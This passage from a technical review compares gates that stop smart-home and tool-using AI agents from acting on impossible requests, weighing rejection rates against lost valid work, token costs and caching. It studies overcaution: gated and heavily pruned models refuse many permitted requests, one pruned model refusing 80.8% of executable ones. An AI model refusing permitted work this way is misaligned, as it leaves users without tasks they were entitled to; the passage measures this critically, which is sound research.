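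Even that advantage may be smaller elsewhere. The benchmark's three categories of problem instruction match the gate's three scores, so the gate checked for exactly the problems in the test. All the instructions also concern one apartment whose contents never change. Across all 206 instructions, including the possible ones, the gate made 173 correct decisions, compared with 169 for the planner with map tools and 175 for the planner with the object list.

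### What the Intent Engine's hallucination rate includes

Islam and Calheiros report a much larger improvement for the Intent Engine, their system for software placement requests, but their hallucination score covers more than hallucinated execution. They checked each of 716 responses for three kinds of error and added the rates together. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 mini, in percent. The middle column shows results for the prompting method with the lowest total, which gave the model six examples and told it to think step by step.

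| Error in the response | Prompt without examples | Best prompting method | Intent Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or invented requirement | 30.45 | 13.41 | 0.84 |
| Wrong or missing value | 19.55 | 26.12 | 7.68 |
| Invalid structure or units | 10.06 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Total | 60.06 | 40.08 | 8.94 |

The total counts a response twice if it has two kinds of error, so it can exceed the share of responses with an error. The reported reduction of 85.1% is relative to a prompt without examples, and the reduction is 78% relative to the best prompting method.

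Invented requirements are the closest match to hallucinated execution. They appeared in 96 responses with the best prompting method and in six with the Intent Engine. These counts include requirements invented for both valid and invalid requests. The Intent Engine rejected 192 of the 195 invalid requests. Most of its remaining errors were wrong or missing values, such as an incorrect figure for the machine with the lowest memory use. An intent router would not fix these errors because the requests are valid.

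The results do not show how much of the improvement comes from checking requests. The Intent Engine restricts the format of drafts, checks each draft with code, and retrieves current values. Islam and Calheiros's ablation removed only the retrieval step, so it did not measure the effect of the code check separately. The code check is also closer to DS-IA's verifier than to its router.

In another test, placement software used the requirements to choose a machine. For 399 valid requests that at least one machine could satisfy, placement failed in 30.8% of cases with the best prompting method and 2.1% with the Intent Engine. Almost all of this improvement was in cases where the software found no matching machine and stopped, which fell from 29.3% to 0.8%. Placements on a machine that did not meet the operator's real requirements fell only from 1.5% to 1.3%, or from six requests to five.

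A placement on the wrong machine resembles forced grounding because the software acts and nothing signals a problem. These requests were all possible, so the test covers mistranslation, not impossible instructions. But like DS-IA's ablation, it shows that a large fall in the total error rate can come mostly from errors that would have stopped by themselves.

### Which impossible requests a router helps with

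A router adds least when the request names something that does not exist and the agent's command keeps that name, because any system that looks up names before it acts can catch these requests. DS-IA's stage 2 refused most of HomeBench's impossible requests without a router, and the planner with map tools refused 37 of TRUST-NAV's 40 requests for missing objects.

Routing can help more when the model would substitute something real for the missing thing, as in the store-room case, because the router sees the user's own words. DS-IA's ablation is the best evidence for this benefit, though the router caught only about a third of the requests that stage 2 had missed. Jin and colleagues did not repeat the test with a larger model as the router.

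A request that names the wrong room for an object falls between these cases. If a user asks for the refrigerator in the bedroom, both names are on the map, so the system has to check the combination. The two rule-based planners refused only 4 of 30 such requests. DS-IA's verifier checks whether the device is in the room, so it would catch the conflict if the generated command still named the bedroom. If the model had silently changed the room to the kitchen, the system could catch the conflict only by checking the user's original request.

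A system can also make that comparison without a separate router. In the system that Masood and colleagues built, the model constructs every command by choosing a room from the home's actual list, then a device in that room, then a function of that device. At each step it also assigns a probability to "none". The system follows the most probable real option, multiplies the three probabilities and refuses if the result is below 0.27. Suppose a user asks for the store room, and the model assigns 0.15 to the study, the most probable room, and most of the rest to "none". The product cannot exceed 0.15, so the system refuses instead of adjusting the study's dehumidifier.

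They tested this on 200 requests for which the home's records hid the necessary function or left it unknown, so the correct answer was always to refuse. Their system refused 88.5% of them, while a model of the same size they had fine-tuned to write commands directly refused 24.5%. The system's lead was much smaller, 67.0% to 62.0%, on another 200 requests in which the device lacked the function, offered it in a new form or did not declare what it could do.

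## How much success on valid instructions does a gate give up?

DS-IA carried out 50.40% of HomeBench's valid single-device requests, while the same language model with four worked examples and no gate carried out 66.96%. In TRUST-NAV's simulated apartment, the gated robot planned 60% of valid instructions correctly, compared with 78% and 86% for two planners without a gate. Both losses are large, but part of each may come from something other than the gate. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often people give impossible instructions, and no published study seems to have measured that properly in real homes.

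### DS-IA's results on valid requests

The table gives the percentage of valid HomeBench requests that each system carried out exactly as required.

| Valid request | Few-shot prompting | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 66.96 | 48.63 | 50.40 |
| Several devices | 37.55 | 9.09 | 50.00 |

Jin and colleagues report that their framework causes "slight recall loss on simple tasks". On single-device requests, the loss is 16.56 percentage points, a quarter of the requests that few-shot prompting got right. That is about 1,025 requests over the full test set. Success on requests for several devices rises by 12.45 points, but the test set has only 245 of these, so the gain is about 30 requests. Across all valid requests, success falls from about 66% to 50%.

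The loss falls on single-device requests partly because one wrong rejection by the router is enough to stop them. That doesn't explain why DS-IA did better than few-shot prompting on longer requests. Neither the router nor the verifier can correct a wrong command, so the gain must come from the generator, which may have received different worked examples or useful notes from the router.

Examples in the prompt can change these scores a great deal on their own. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B without a gate, it carried out 30.40% of valid single-device requests with no examples, 73.35% with one example of a valid request, and 66.96% with four examples that included refusals. Examples are optional in DS-IA's generator prompt, and Jin and colleagues do not report how many they used. If DS-IA had fewer examples than its competitor, some of the 16.56 points would be due to that difference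 rather than the gate.

The ablation test could have shown how much of this loss comes from the router wrongly rejecting valid instructions, but its results cover only rejection, calls and tokens. The router stopped 181 of the 1,000 tasks. If the tasks follow HomeBench's usual mix, about 356 of them are valid single-device requests, and a loss of 16.56 points would be about 59 of those. Wrong rejections could therefore account for all of the loss or very little of it.

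### Wrong refusals and wrong plans in TRUST-NAV

Sobczak and colleagues report two figures for valid instructions that together show how each system failed. Decision accuracy is the share of instructions on which the system rightly chose to act, and plan accuracy is the share for which it produced exactly the right sequence of objects to visit. Decision accuracy minus plan accuracy is the share on which the system acted but planned wrongly. On the instructions where it did not act, the system either wrongly refused or asked an unnecessary question.

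The table applies this to the 61 valid instructions with several steps.

| System | Correct plan | Wrong plan | Refused or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gate and planner | 26 (42.6%) | 18 (29.5%) | 17 (27.9%) |
| Planner with map tools | 40 (65.6%) | 8 (13.1%) | 13 (21.3%) |
| Planner with object list | 49 (80.3%) | 8 (13.1%) | 4 (6.6%) |

The gated system produced 14 fewer correct plans than the planner with the same model and map tools. It refused or asked about four more instructions and made ten more wrong plans. Sobczak and colleagues say the lower score is expected because their framework is more conservative about acting, but that doesn't explain the additional wrong plans.

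A gate that only passes or stops instructions cannot cause those ten. If the planner behind it worked like the ungated one, the gate could only reduce the number of wrong plans. The increase might come from differences between the two planners' prompts or from variation between runs. Some of the wrong plans may also contain only minor errors, since visiting the right objects in the wrong order counts as a failure.

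A planner without a gate can also be too cautious. The planner with map tools has no gate, but it refused or questioned 13 valid instructions, compared with four for the simpler planner. Sobczak and colleagues do not separate refusals from questions, which matters because a user can answer an unnecessary question and still get the task done.

The gated system got 31 of the 34 single-step instructions right and refused or asked about the other three. The planner with map tools got all 34 right, and the planner with the object list got 33.

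These failures also change the overall ranking. The gated system is slightly ahead of the planner with map tools when only decisions count. If a valid instruction counts as correct only when the plan is right, the gated system scores 155 out of 206, behind the planner with map tools at 161 and the planner with the object list at 167.

### The break-even point

A gate that loses valid requests but stops impossible ones can raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on how common each kind is. Suppose a share *q* of instructions is unexecutable. If *V* is valid success and *R* is the rejection rate, then

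> overall accuracy = (1 − *q*) × *V* + *q* × *R*

For single-device requests, moving from few-shot prompting to DS-IA lowers *V* by 0.1656 and raises *R* by 0.7297 (from 14.07% to 87.04%). The two systems are equally accurate when the loss equals the gain:

> (1 − *q*) × 0.1656 = *q* × 0.7297
>
> *q* = 0.1656 / (0.1656 + 0.7297) ≈ 0.185

DS-IA is therefore more accurate overall if more than about 18.5% of requests are impossible. In HomeBench, 52% of single-device requests are impossible, which strongly favours DS-IA.

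This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If acting on an impossible request costs *k* times as much as failing a valid one, the condition becomes

> (1 − *q*) × 0.1656 = *k* × *q* × 0.7297

With *k* = 10, the break-even point falls to about 2.2%. The table shows the overall accuracy of both systems for several values of *q*. The last column gives the *k* at which they would be equally good.

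| Impossible requests | Few-shot prompting | DS-IA | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 65.6% | 51.3% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 64.3% | 52.2% | 4.3 |
| 18.5% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |
| 52% (HomeBench) | 39.3% | 69.5% | 0.2 |

Sampling error matters little here. If Jin and colleagues scored the full test set, it puts the first break-even point between about 17% and 20%. The assumptions matter more:

- **The rates do not depend on the mix.** This is reasonable when a system handles each request separately, but real requests may be easier or harder than HomeBench's.
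- **Every failed valid request costs the same.** In practice, refusing to turn on a lamp is less serious than unlocking a door when the user asked to lock it.
- **Every missed refusal costs the same.** This is the weakest assumption. Most of few-shot prompting's missed refusals were probably harmless commands for missing devices.

If only one in five missed refusals changes a real device, each of those is ten times as bad as a failed valid request, and the others do no harm, the average *k* is 2 and the break-even point is about 10%. This figure is approximate because DS-IA's verifier removes the harmless misses and leaves the harmful ones, so the average harm per miss differs between the two systems.

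The comparison also covers the whole of DS-IA, but a designer who already has the verifier needs to know only what the router adds. In the ablation, the router raised the rejection rate by 5.4 points. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the router is worth adding if it lowers valid success by less than 5.4 × *q* / (1 − *q*) points. When 5% of requests are impossible, that limit is 0.28 points, or about one valid request in 350. With *k* = 10, it rises to 2.8 points. The router's effect on valid success is unknown, but a loss near 16 points would be far too high in either case.

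In TRUST-NAV, the gate refused no more impossible instructions than the planner with map tools did, so no share of impossible instructions would make the gate worthwhile by comparison. If all instructions were either valid or ambiguous, the gate would break even when about 38% were ambiguous.

### How often do people ask for impossible things?

Researchers cannot answer this with HomeBench's generated requests. To answer it properly, they would have to check what people say against the rooms, devices and functions in those people's homes. Three studies provide partial evidence.

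The closest study is *Reject or Not?* (Men, Hu and colleagues, 2025), conducted at the Chinese appliance maker Midea. Its dataset contains 11,913 utterances from the company's logs, in a mix that the researchers say reflects real use. It includes 9,872 commands that Midea's products support, 26 that they don't, and 232 that are clearly unreasonable, such as setting an air conditioner to 40 degrees. The last two groups make up 2.5% of these 10,130 commands.

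This probably underestimates *q*, because a command counts as supported if the brand offers the function, even if the household doesn't own the device. The store-room request would count as supported because Midea presumably sells a dehumidifier.

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put Amazon Echo speakers in 15 older adults' homes for four weeks. In 130 of 2,552 exchanges (5.1%), Alexa heard the request correctly but gave a stock reply that it did not know how to help. The 2,552 exchanges covered everything people said to the speaker, including requests for music, reminders and facts. One of the 130 requests Alexa could not help with was "tell me something wonderful", which a current language model could easily answer. The figure therefore reflects Alexa's limits at the time more than what people had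 in their homes.

The third study, *PAIR* (2026), suggests a much higher share, but its 1,443 requests, collected from 108 people, were for household robots. Even if every device function had a software interface, those interfaces would be enough for only 39.6% of the requests. The other 60.4% needed the robot to move or perceive something, so an agent without a robot could not fully carry them out. People who know they are talking to a smart speaker presumably make fewer such requests, so the share of impossible requests may depend heavily on what users believe the agent can do.

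At the two lower shares, 2.5% and 5.1%, DS-IA would be worth using only if acting on an impossible request were about nine or four times as bad, respectively, as failing a valid one. That ratio would be hard to justify in a home where the agent controls only lights and speakers. It is more plausible where the agent can open a door or turn on an oven, provided that failing to refuse an impossible request would actually lead the agent to operate those devices.

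A wrong refusal could also do more harm than it appears. Mahmood and colleagues found that when Alexa gave its stock reply, the user's next attempt solved the problem only 10.8% of the time. Many of those requests were beyond Alexa however the user phrased them, but a user who gets the same reply to a request Alexa can carry out can't tell that it is worth trying again.

### Choosing a threshold

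Some gates estimate how likely an instruction is to be executable, which lets a developer choose how cautious they should be. Let *p* be that probability, *c*_A the cost of acting on an impossible instruction, and *c*_F the cost of refusing a possible one. Assume for now that the agent carries out every valid instruction it receives and acts on every impossible one. Passing an instruction then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*_A, and refusing it has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_F. The gate should refuse when refusing is cheaper:

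> *p* < *c*_A / (*c*_A + *c*_F)

If refusing a valid instruction is as bad as acting on an impossible one, the gate should accept an instruction when the probability that the agent can carry it out is at least 0.5. If acting on an impossible instruction is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. The gate should then refuse an instruction even when there is an 85% chance that the agent could carry it out.

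A verifier lowers the threshold. If a share *m* of the impossible instructions that the router passes gets through the later checks, the expected cost of passing an instruction is *m* × (1 − *p*) × *c*_A, and the threshold becomes

> *m* × *c*_A / (*m* × *c*_A + *c*_F)

When run without the router, DS-IA's second stage missed 16.7% of impossible single-device requests. With *m* = 0.167, the threshold is 0.14 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.63 if acting wrongly is ten times as bad. A router in front of a good verifier should therefore stop far fewer instructions than one working alone. These figures assume that the verifier catches doubtful requests as often as clear ones, which may not be true of forced grounding.

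The same reasoning underlies a rule that C. K. Chow set out in 1970, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Chow considered a classifier that can decline to give an answer. Let *w*_c, *w*_e and *w*_r be the costs of a correct answer, an error and declining, and let *p* now be the probability that the best answer is correct. Answering costs *p* × *w*_c + (1 − *p*) × *w*_e on average, so the classifier should decline when

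> 1 − *p* > (*w*_r − *w*_c) / (*w*_e − *w*_c)

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives this ratio as the basis of Chow's threshold. In the two-class example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 0.2 for declining, 1 for an error and zero for a correct answer. The classifier answers if either class has a probability above 0.8 and declines otherwise.

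For an agent, declining in Chow's sense is more like asking the user than refusing, because a refusal is itself an answer, and the correct one if the instruction is impossible. With the penalties above, the limits for asking are 0.2 and 0.8, the same as in the LookOut example, if the user's reply can settle whether the request is possible.

The more cautious a gate already is, the fewer errors it prevents with each additional request it asks about. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the threshold. If a gate asks whenever the risk of error exceeds 30%, moving ten more requests from acting to asking would prevent about three errors. At a 5% threshold, moving twenty more would prevent about one.

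All of this requires accurate probabilities, which language models do not reliably provide. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) advises against Chow's rule when confidence is only estimated from data, and describes an alternative that sets the threshold from measured error rates and the cost of each outcome. To apply this to a gate, a developer would run the gate on labelled requests, record the rejection and false refusal rates at each threshold, and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost for the expected *q* and *k*.

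A threshold is hard to interpret by itself. Masood and colleagues built a controller that refuses when the product of its three confidence scores is below 0.27. If that product were the true probability that the action is right, this threshold would make sense only if a wrong action were about a third as bad as a wrong refusal, which seems unlikely for a system that can unlock a front door. The product probably understates the real probability, since three scores of 0.65 multiply to about 0.27.

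The results suggest that a threshold need not greatly reduce success on possible requests. On a test with varied wording, the controller's overall accuracy was within four points of the best competing system. But that accuracy covers both possible and impossible requests, so the loss on possible ones could be larger.

Changing the prompt can also make a gate stricter or more lenient, without a numerical threshold. Men and colleagues asked language models to accept or reject each utterance in the Midea dataset, first with a general prompt and then with a refined one. The table compares GPT-5-Chat's results with those of their system, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model that also uses the household's earlier conversations and a record of past wrong rejections.

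| System | Unreasonable commands rejected | Supported commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, general prompt | 54.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat, refined prompt | 36.7% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuned system | 41.8% | 99.2% |

The refined prompt made GPT-5-Chat more lenient. Over the whole dataset, these rates mean it would accept about 41 more unreasonable commands and about 1,080 more supported ones. The stricter prompt would be better only if accepting an unreasonable command did more than about 26 times the harm of rejecting a supported one.

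The fine-tuned system did better than the refined prompt in both columns, so it was better at telling the two kinds of command apart. Its false refusal rate of 0.8% shows that a small model can screen requests while wrongly refusing few valid ones. However, Men and colleagues trained it on speech from real users of the same kind of assistant, and it didn't have to check an inventory of the home.

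### Why a rejection rate is not enough

Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) found in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* that a model can reach a near-perfect rejection rate by refusing most requests of any kind. The study, from Amazon's Alexa Home AI group, tested pruning, which removes parts of a neural network to reduce the computing resources it needs. The researchers pruned each model, retrained it on smart-home tasks, and tested it on HomeBench and two other datasets.

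Before pruning, Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of HomeBench's executable requests. Pruning half of the model with FLAP, which cuts channels within layers, raised this to 80.8%, and the pruned model withheld action on 99.9% of infeasible requests. With Angular, which removes whole layers, the model refused 56.2% of executable requests and withheld action on 86.8% of infeasible ones.

The Angular model was better than the FLAP model at distinguishing feasible requests from infeasible ones. Its refusal rate was 31 points higher on infeasible requests than on feasible ones, compared with 19 points for the FLAP model. The FLAP model refused infeasible requests more often than the Angular model did, but it refused feasible requests almost as often as infeasible ones.

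Zhang and colleagues suggest that a refusal is easier to produce than a command, which needs the right device and the right value. A model that can no longer identify the right device may therefore default to refusing. Their measurements fit this explanation. Across the non-specialised ("dense") models, pruning by half lowered accuracy by 24.2 points on the device, 21.1 on the operation, 20.7 on the value and 14.5 on the name of the setting.

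This matters in practice because a router runs on every request, which gives designers good reason to use a small, cheap model. Jin and colleagues plan to move their router to one. Light pruning did little damage. At 10% pruning, seven of eight combinations of dense model and pruning method lost less than 0.6 points of accuracy. But a developer who tested a heavily pruned router only on impossible requests would see no sign of a problem.

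HomeBench's retrieval experiment shows that a rejection rate can rise because the model has less information. To shorten the prompt, Li and colleagues gave Qwen only the rooms that a search ranked as most relevant to the request. Its scores rose on invalid requests and fell on valid ones.

The search often returned the wrong rooms. It missed the device's status for most single-device instructions, and for 76.0% of single-device instructions it returned nothing useful about the functions the model could call. For instructions involving several devices, it returned none of the needed status information in 46.5% of cases, some of it in 46.7%, and all of it in about 7%.

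The model cannot distinguish a device left out of the prompt from one missing from the home, so it tends to refuse requests for either. Its score on invalid requests therefore improved even though it got no better at recognising them.

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of requests in the test, so it does not show how much success on valid instructions a gate gives up. A program that answered every HomeBench request with the right number of error markers would get about 39.5% of the test set right without operating any device. Few-shot prompting with Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.98%. DS-IA scored 58.56%, well above both, but much of its lead over few-shot prompting comes from the large share of impossible requests.

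Decision accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating success. In TRUST-NAV, the planner that follows fixed rules step by step chose to act on all 61 valid multi-step instructions and so got a perfect decision score, but it planned only nine correctly.

To judge what a gate costs and what it gains, a reader needs several results from the same test:

- the rejection rate and the false refusal rate, at several thresholds if the gate has one;
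- valid success, with failures divided into refusals, unnecessary questions and wrong actions;
- the number of requests of each kind, so that the reader can recalculate overall accuracy for a different mix;
- the share of missed refusals that changed a real device;
- the same results for the system with only the gate removed.

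## Why check before generation rather than after it?

Checking before generation can stop an impossible request before the agent does any work on it, while checking afterward tests a finished command, which ordinary code can do quickly and exactly. DS-IA does both. Over 1,000 tasks, its router, which does the early check, saved about 428,000 generator tokens but used 3.26 million. In a system like that, the reason to have a router is to prevent errors. In agents that make many model calls per task, a router can also save money.

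### What an early check offers

When an agent rejects an instruction before generating any action, it has no output to discard, the user gets a clear reason for the refusal, and a later check can't miss a faulty command because the agent never generated one.

How much generation an early check avoids depends on what the agent would have done next. In DS-IA, the check avoids a single call to the generator. An agent like SAGE may make many calls while it searches for a device that isn't there. Each call includes the whole conversation so far, so the total input grows quickly. Guerin and Guerin (2026) estimate in *KAIJU* that such an agent sends the model about 63,000 tokens for a task with seven tool calls and 250,000 for one with 18.

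An early check can also cover later steps in a long task. Dantas and colleagues point out that a check on each action as it comes up cannot cover actions the system has not generated yet.

Giving the user a clear reason for a rejection is less of an advantage of early checking than it seems. The code in DS-IA's second stage can identify which lookup failed, and in Jin and colleagues' published algorithm it adds the missing device to a message for the user. Early rejection in the same algorithm returns a fixed sentence, "Operation rejected: No valid device." The router has better information only when the generator would have substituted something else for what was missing, because the code then has no failure to report.

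That leaves the faulty commands that a later check would miss. In DS-IA's ablation, the router removed about a third of them.

### What a late check offers

A late check works on exact names, so unlike a router, it doesn't have to interpret the user's words. It can also catch mistakes the model made while writing the command.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, measured how often agents make such mistakes. ToolGate keeps a list of facts that it has verified, such as the user's location, and gives each tool a contract in a notation from program verification:

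> {*P*} *t* {*Q*}

Here *t* is the tool. The precondition *P* must hold before the agent may call it, and the postcondition *Q* must hold for the result before ToolGate adds it to the verified facts. When the model generates a tool request, ToolGate finds suitable candidates, drops those whose preconditions fail, and calls one of the rest. If the result fails the postcondition, ToolGate discards it and tries another tool.

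In one of ToolGate's printed examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The precondition, a known location, is met. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but the contract also requires humidity, so ToolGate discards the answer and calls a second tool. The first answer would probably have satisfied the user. An overly strict contract can therefore waste work, much as a wrong refusal does.

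ToolGate rejected 29.4% of tool calls on MCP-Universe, a benchmark in which agents use real online services. The table shows each reason for rejection as a share of all calls.

| When | Reason for rejection | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Invented value, such as a file ID that does not exist | 8.4% |
| Before the call | Wrong format | 5.1% |
| Before the call | Required earlier step missing | 4.1% |
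| After the call | Empty result | 6.3% |
| After the call | Result does not fit the request | 3.7% |
| After the call | Result inconsistent with the recorded state | 1.8% |

A router would have caught few of these. A request to change a file may be possible to carry out, and it does not contain the false ID that the model later makes up. Calls in the wrong format and attempts to modify a file before the agent has permission also arise after the request.

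The printed algorithm tests the precondition before the model writes the tool's arguments, so catching an invented value must require a further check that the algorithm does not include. The paper also does not report how many of the rejected calls were correct.

The rejections seem to help overall. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of tasks across three areas of MCP-Universe. Removing preconditions lowered this to 52.5%, removing postconditions to 46.2%, and removing both to 37.6%. Postconditions, which check results, contributed more than preconditions, although they rejected fewer calls.

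A postcondition runs after the tool has acted. That does no harm in a weather search, where the agent can ignore a bad answer, but if the tool unlocks a door, rejecting the result does not lock it again.

Even strict checks before the call can miss a wrong target. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), the model never writes arguments, and every value must come from a recorded source. Yet in an example task that needs weather forecasts for several cities, a redundant second lookup for Paris passes the same checks as the required lookup for Nice. The system judges whether a value refers to the intended thing only after the call, which is too late if the call has changed something.

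### KAIJU: hiding tools, then testing each call

KAIJU combines an early restriction with a late check. A language model plans the task, and separate software runs the tools. The planner's prompt lists only the tools the agent may use for the task, so the planner should normally request only those. If it invents a tool name anyway, the software rejects it.

Before each remaining call, code applies three tests in order of cost:

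> *t* ∈ *S*
>
> *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*ₛ)
>
> *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

1. **Scope.** The tool *t* must be in the permitted set *S*.
2. **Impact.** *I* is the impact of calling the tool with parameters *p*: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. It must not exceed *σ*, the limit set by whoever started the task, or *c*ₛ, a separate limit for that tool.
3. **Clearance.** An outside service must approve the call for user *u*. If the service does not answer, the software blocks the call.

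Suppose a household rates the impact of reading a thermostat as 0, switching a lamp as 1 and unlocking a door as 2. A scheduled routine with a limit of 0 could read the temperature but not change anything. A resident with a limit of 1 could switch the lamp, but the software would block a command to unlock the door, whatever led the model to write it.

These tests do not use a language model, and Guerin and Guerin report that the tests add less than a millisecond. The request for clearance takes longer if the service is on another machine. Guerin and Guerin measured speed and task completion but not how many improper calls the tests stop.

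The tests cover permission, so they do not replace a check on whether the store room exists. A designer could have the clearance service consult an inventory of the home, but the service would still receive only the command, not what the user said.

KAIJU also deliberately withholds the reason for a refusal. A blocked call returns a generic error, so that neither the model nor an attacker manipulating it can work out the rules by trial and error. This makes sense for security but is poorly suited to impossible requests. After a failure, KAIJU has a model repair the plan by changing the parameters, choosing another tool or skipping the step. If the home has no store room and the model receives only a generic error, it might try the study next, and the repair step would then produce forced grounding. Guerin and Guerin do not test this case.

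### What DS-IA's router costs

Jin and colleagues counted the calls and tokens DS-IA used with and without the router. This ablation gives the clearest figures for how much compute checking first takes.

| System | Router calls | Router tokens | Generator calls | Generator tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the router | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,982,070 | 2,982,070 |
| Full DS-IA | 1,000 | 3,262,848 | 819 | 2,554,231 | 5,817,079 |

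The router cut generator calls by 18.1% and saved 427,839 generator tokens, but it used 7.6 tokens for each one it saved, so total token use rose by 95%.

More rejections would not solve this. If the router uses *c*_R tokens per request, the generator uses *c*_G, and the router rejects a share *s* of requests, the router saves tokens only when

> *s* × *c*_G > *c*_R

On average, the router used 3,263 tokens per request, and the generator used 2,982 when run alone. The router would therefore use more tokens than it saved even if it rejected every request.

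The average generator call also grew from 2,982 to 3,119 tokens. The requests that reached the generator may have been longer, or the extra tokens may be the router's reasoning, which Jin and colleagues say they pass to the generator.

### Are the router's tokens cheaper?

Jin and colleagues reply that writing tokens costs more than reading them, and that the router mostly reads the state of the home while the generator writes code.

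Generating text with a model is generally more expensive than having it read text. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes how a model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. Prices reflect this. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output at five times the price of input for its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page has the same ratio, at $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens.

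Even so, a ratio of five is not enough. Suppose the router used only input tokens, and all 427,839 tokens saved in the generator were output tokens. At five times the price, the saving would be worth 2.14 million input tokens, well below the 3.26 million that the router used. Even under these very favourable assumptions, output tokens would have to cost 7.6 times as much as input tokens for the router to break even.

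The actual comparison is much less favorable to the router, because most of the tokens the generator processes are input too. Its prompt includes the snapshot and the function list, which Li and colleagues put at more than 3,000 tokens, while its answer to a single-device request is one line of roughly 10 to 15 tokens. Almost all of the "generation tokens" that the router saved were therefore prompt tokens.

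The router may well write more than the generator does, because it has to explain each decision. Its printed prompt has no function list, yet its calls used 281 more tokens on average than the generator's. Jin and colleagues do not report input and output tokens separately, so it is unclear whether the router wrote several hundred tokens per request or its actual prompt was longer than the printed one.

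*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that writing also accounts for nearly all the energy a model uses, in proportion to the number of tokens written. This supports Jin and colleagues' premise but counts against a router that writes an explanation for every request. The same study found that writing takes most of the time when prompts are short, but reading takes most of it beyond a certain prompt length. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the resources that reading uses, which matter more as prompts grow.

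The router also delays requests that the agent can carry out. These take two model calls instead of one, because the generator cannot start until the router has finished. An impossible request takes one model call whether the router rejects it or a lookup checks the generator's output, so the user waits about as long for the refusal.

Jin and colleagues do not report times, but Guerin and Guerin's tests of KAIJU give a rough idea of how much time an extra first step adds. KAIJU's three modes averaged 3.9 to 5.1 seconds on ten simple queries, compared with 3.6 seconds for an agent that acted without planning first. On complex queries, KAIJU's fastest mode took 9.5 seconds and the other agent took 28.9. That gain came from running tools in parallel and keeping prompts short, so a router alone would not produce it.

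### Prompt caching

Prompt caching could make the second reading of the home's state much cheaper, because cached tokens can cost about a tenth of the usual price. The provider stores the computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts in the same way. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the match must be exact from the first token, and that any change prevents reuse from that point on.

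DS-IA's two stages cannot benefit from this with the prompts as printed, because the prompts differ from the first sentence onward. The generator therefore has to process the snapshot again. A developer could fix this by putting the snapshot and function list first in both prompts and each stage's own instructions last.

At Anthropic's usual rates, storing a prompt for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times that price. If the two stages shared nearly the whole prompt, the router would add about 35% to the cost of reading it once, instead of doubling that cost as it does now.

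Caching across user requests is harder because the snapshot changes whenever a lamp goes on or off. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) recommend putting changing content at the end in *Don't Break the Cache*. For a home, this means listing the rooms, devices and functions first and the current settings after them. The router would not use outdated settings from the cache, because a changed snapshot no longer matches and the model processes the new text.

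Lumer and colleagues tested four models on research tasks with 10,000-token system prompts. With the best caching method for each model, costs fell by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. A smart home would probably gain less because its prompts are shorter. The minimum length for caching is between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so some models might not cache a 3,000-token prompt. A five-minute cache would also expire between commands in a household that gives one command an hour.

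Caching can also fail without anyone noticing. Zhang, Guo and colleagues studied 120 caching faults in ten open-source agents, and 108 of them produced no error. In another program, PrivateGPT, the system prompt started with the time, down to a fraction of a second, so no two prompts matched. The developer fixed this by including only the date. A home snapshot that starts with the current time would have the same problem.

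### A smaller router

Using a cheaper model as the router also cuts the cost. Anthropic describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as suitable for classification and routing. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. The table applies these prices to the token counts from DS-IA's ablation, with all tokens priced as input and each router assumed to reject the same 181 requests.

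| Router | Generator | Cost without router | Cost with router | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | $23.86 | $46.54 | +95% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | $23.86 | $20.76 | −13% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | $5.96 | $5.43 | −9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | $0.30 | $0.58 | +95% |

A cheap router in front of an expensive generator can therefore save more than it costs, but these savings depend on HomeBench's large share of impossible requests. If only 5% of requests were impossible, a perfect router would avoid 5% of generator calls. With Sonnet as the generator, that would save $0.30 per 1,000 requests, slightly less than the router's $0.33 cost. With Fable, it would save $1.19.

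Using a separate model for routing also loses the shared cache, because one model cannot reuse another's stored computation. A developer therefore has to choose between a small router and a prompt that both stages share.

Another reason Jin and colleagues want a small router is that it could run inside the home, which would reduce delay and keep the home's state off the provider's servers. That state would stay private only if the generator also ran locally, since it receives the same snapshot. The developer would also have to check the small router's false refusal rate.

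### Which order suits which agent

For an agent that turns one sentence into one command, the developer should build the post-generation check first. It adds almost no overhead, and in DS-IA it was enough to refuse most impossible requests without a router. If the agent controls only lamps and speakers, the developer may reasonably leave out the router.

Adding a router makes more sense when substituting a different target could do damage, as with locks, ovens or payments, and when the environment contains similar names. The router adds a second comparison between the user's words and the environment. The check after generation should stay, to catch the generator's own errors.

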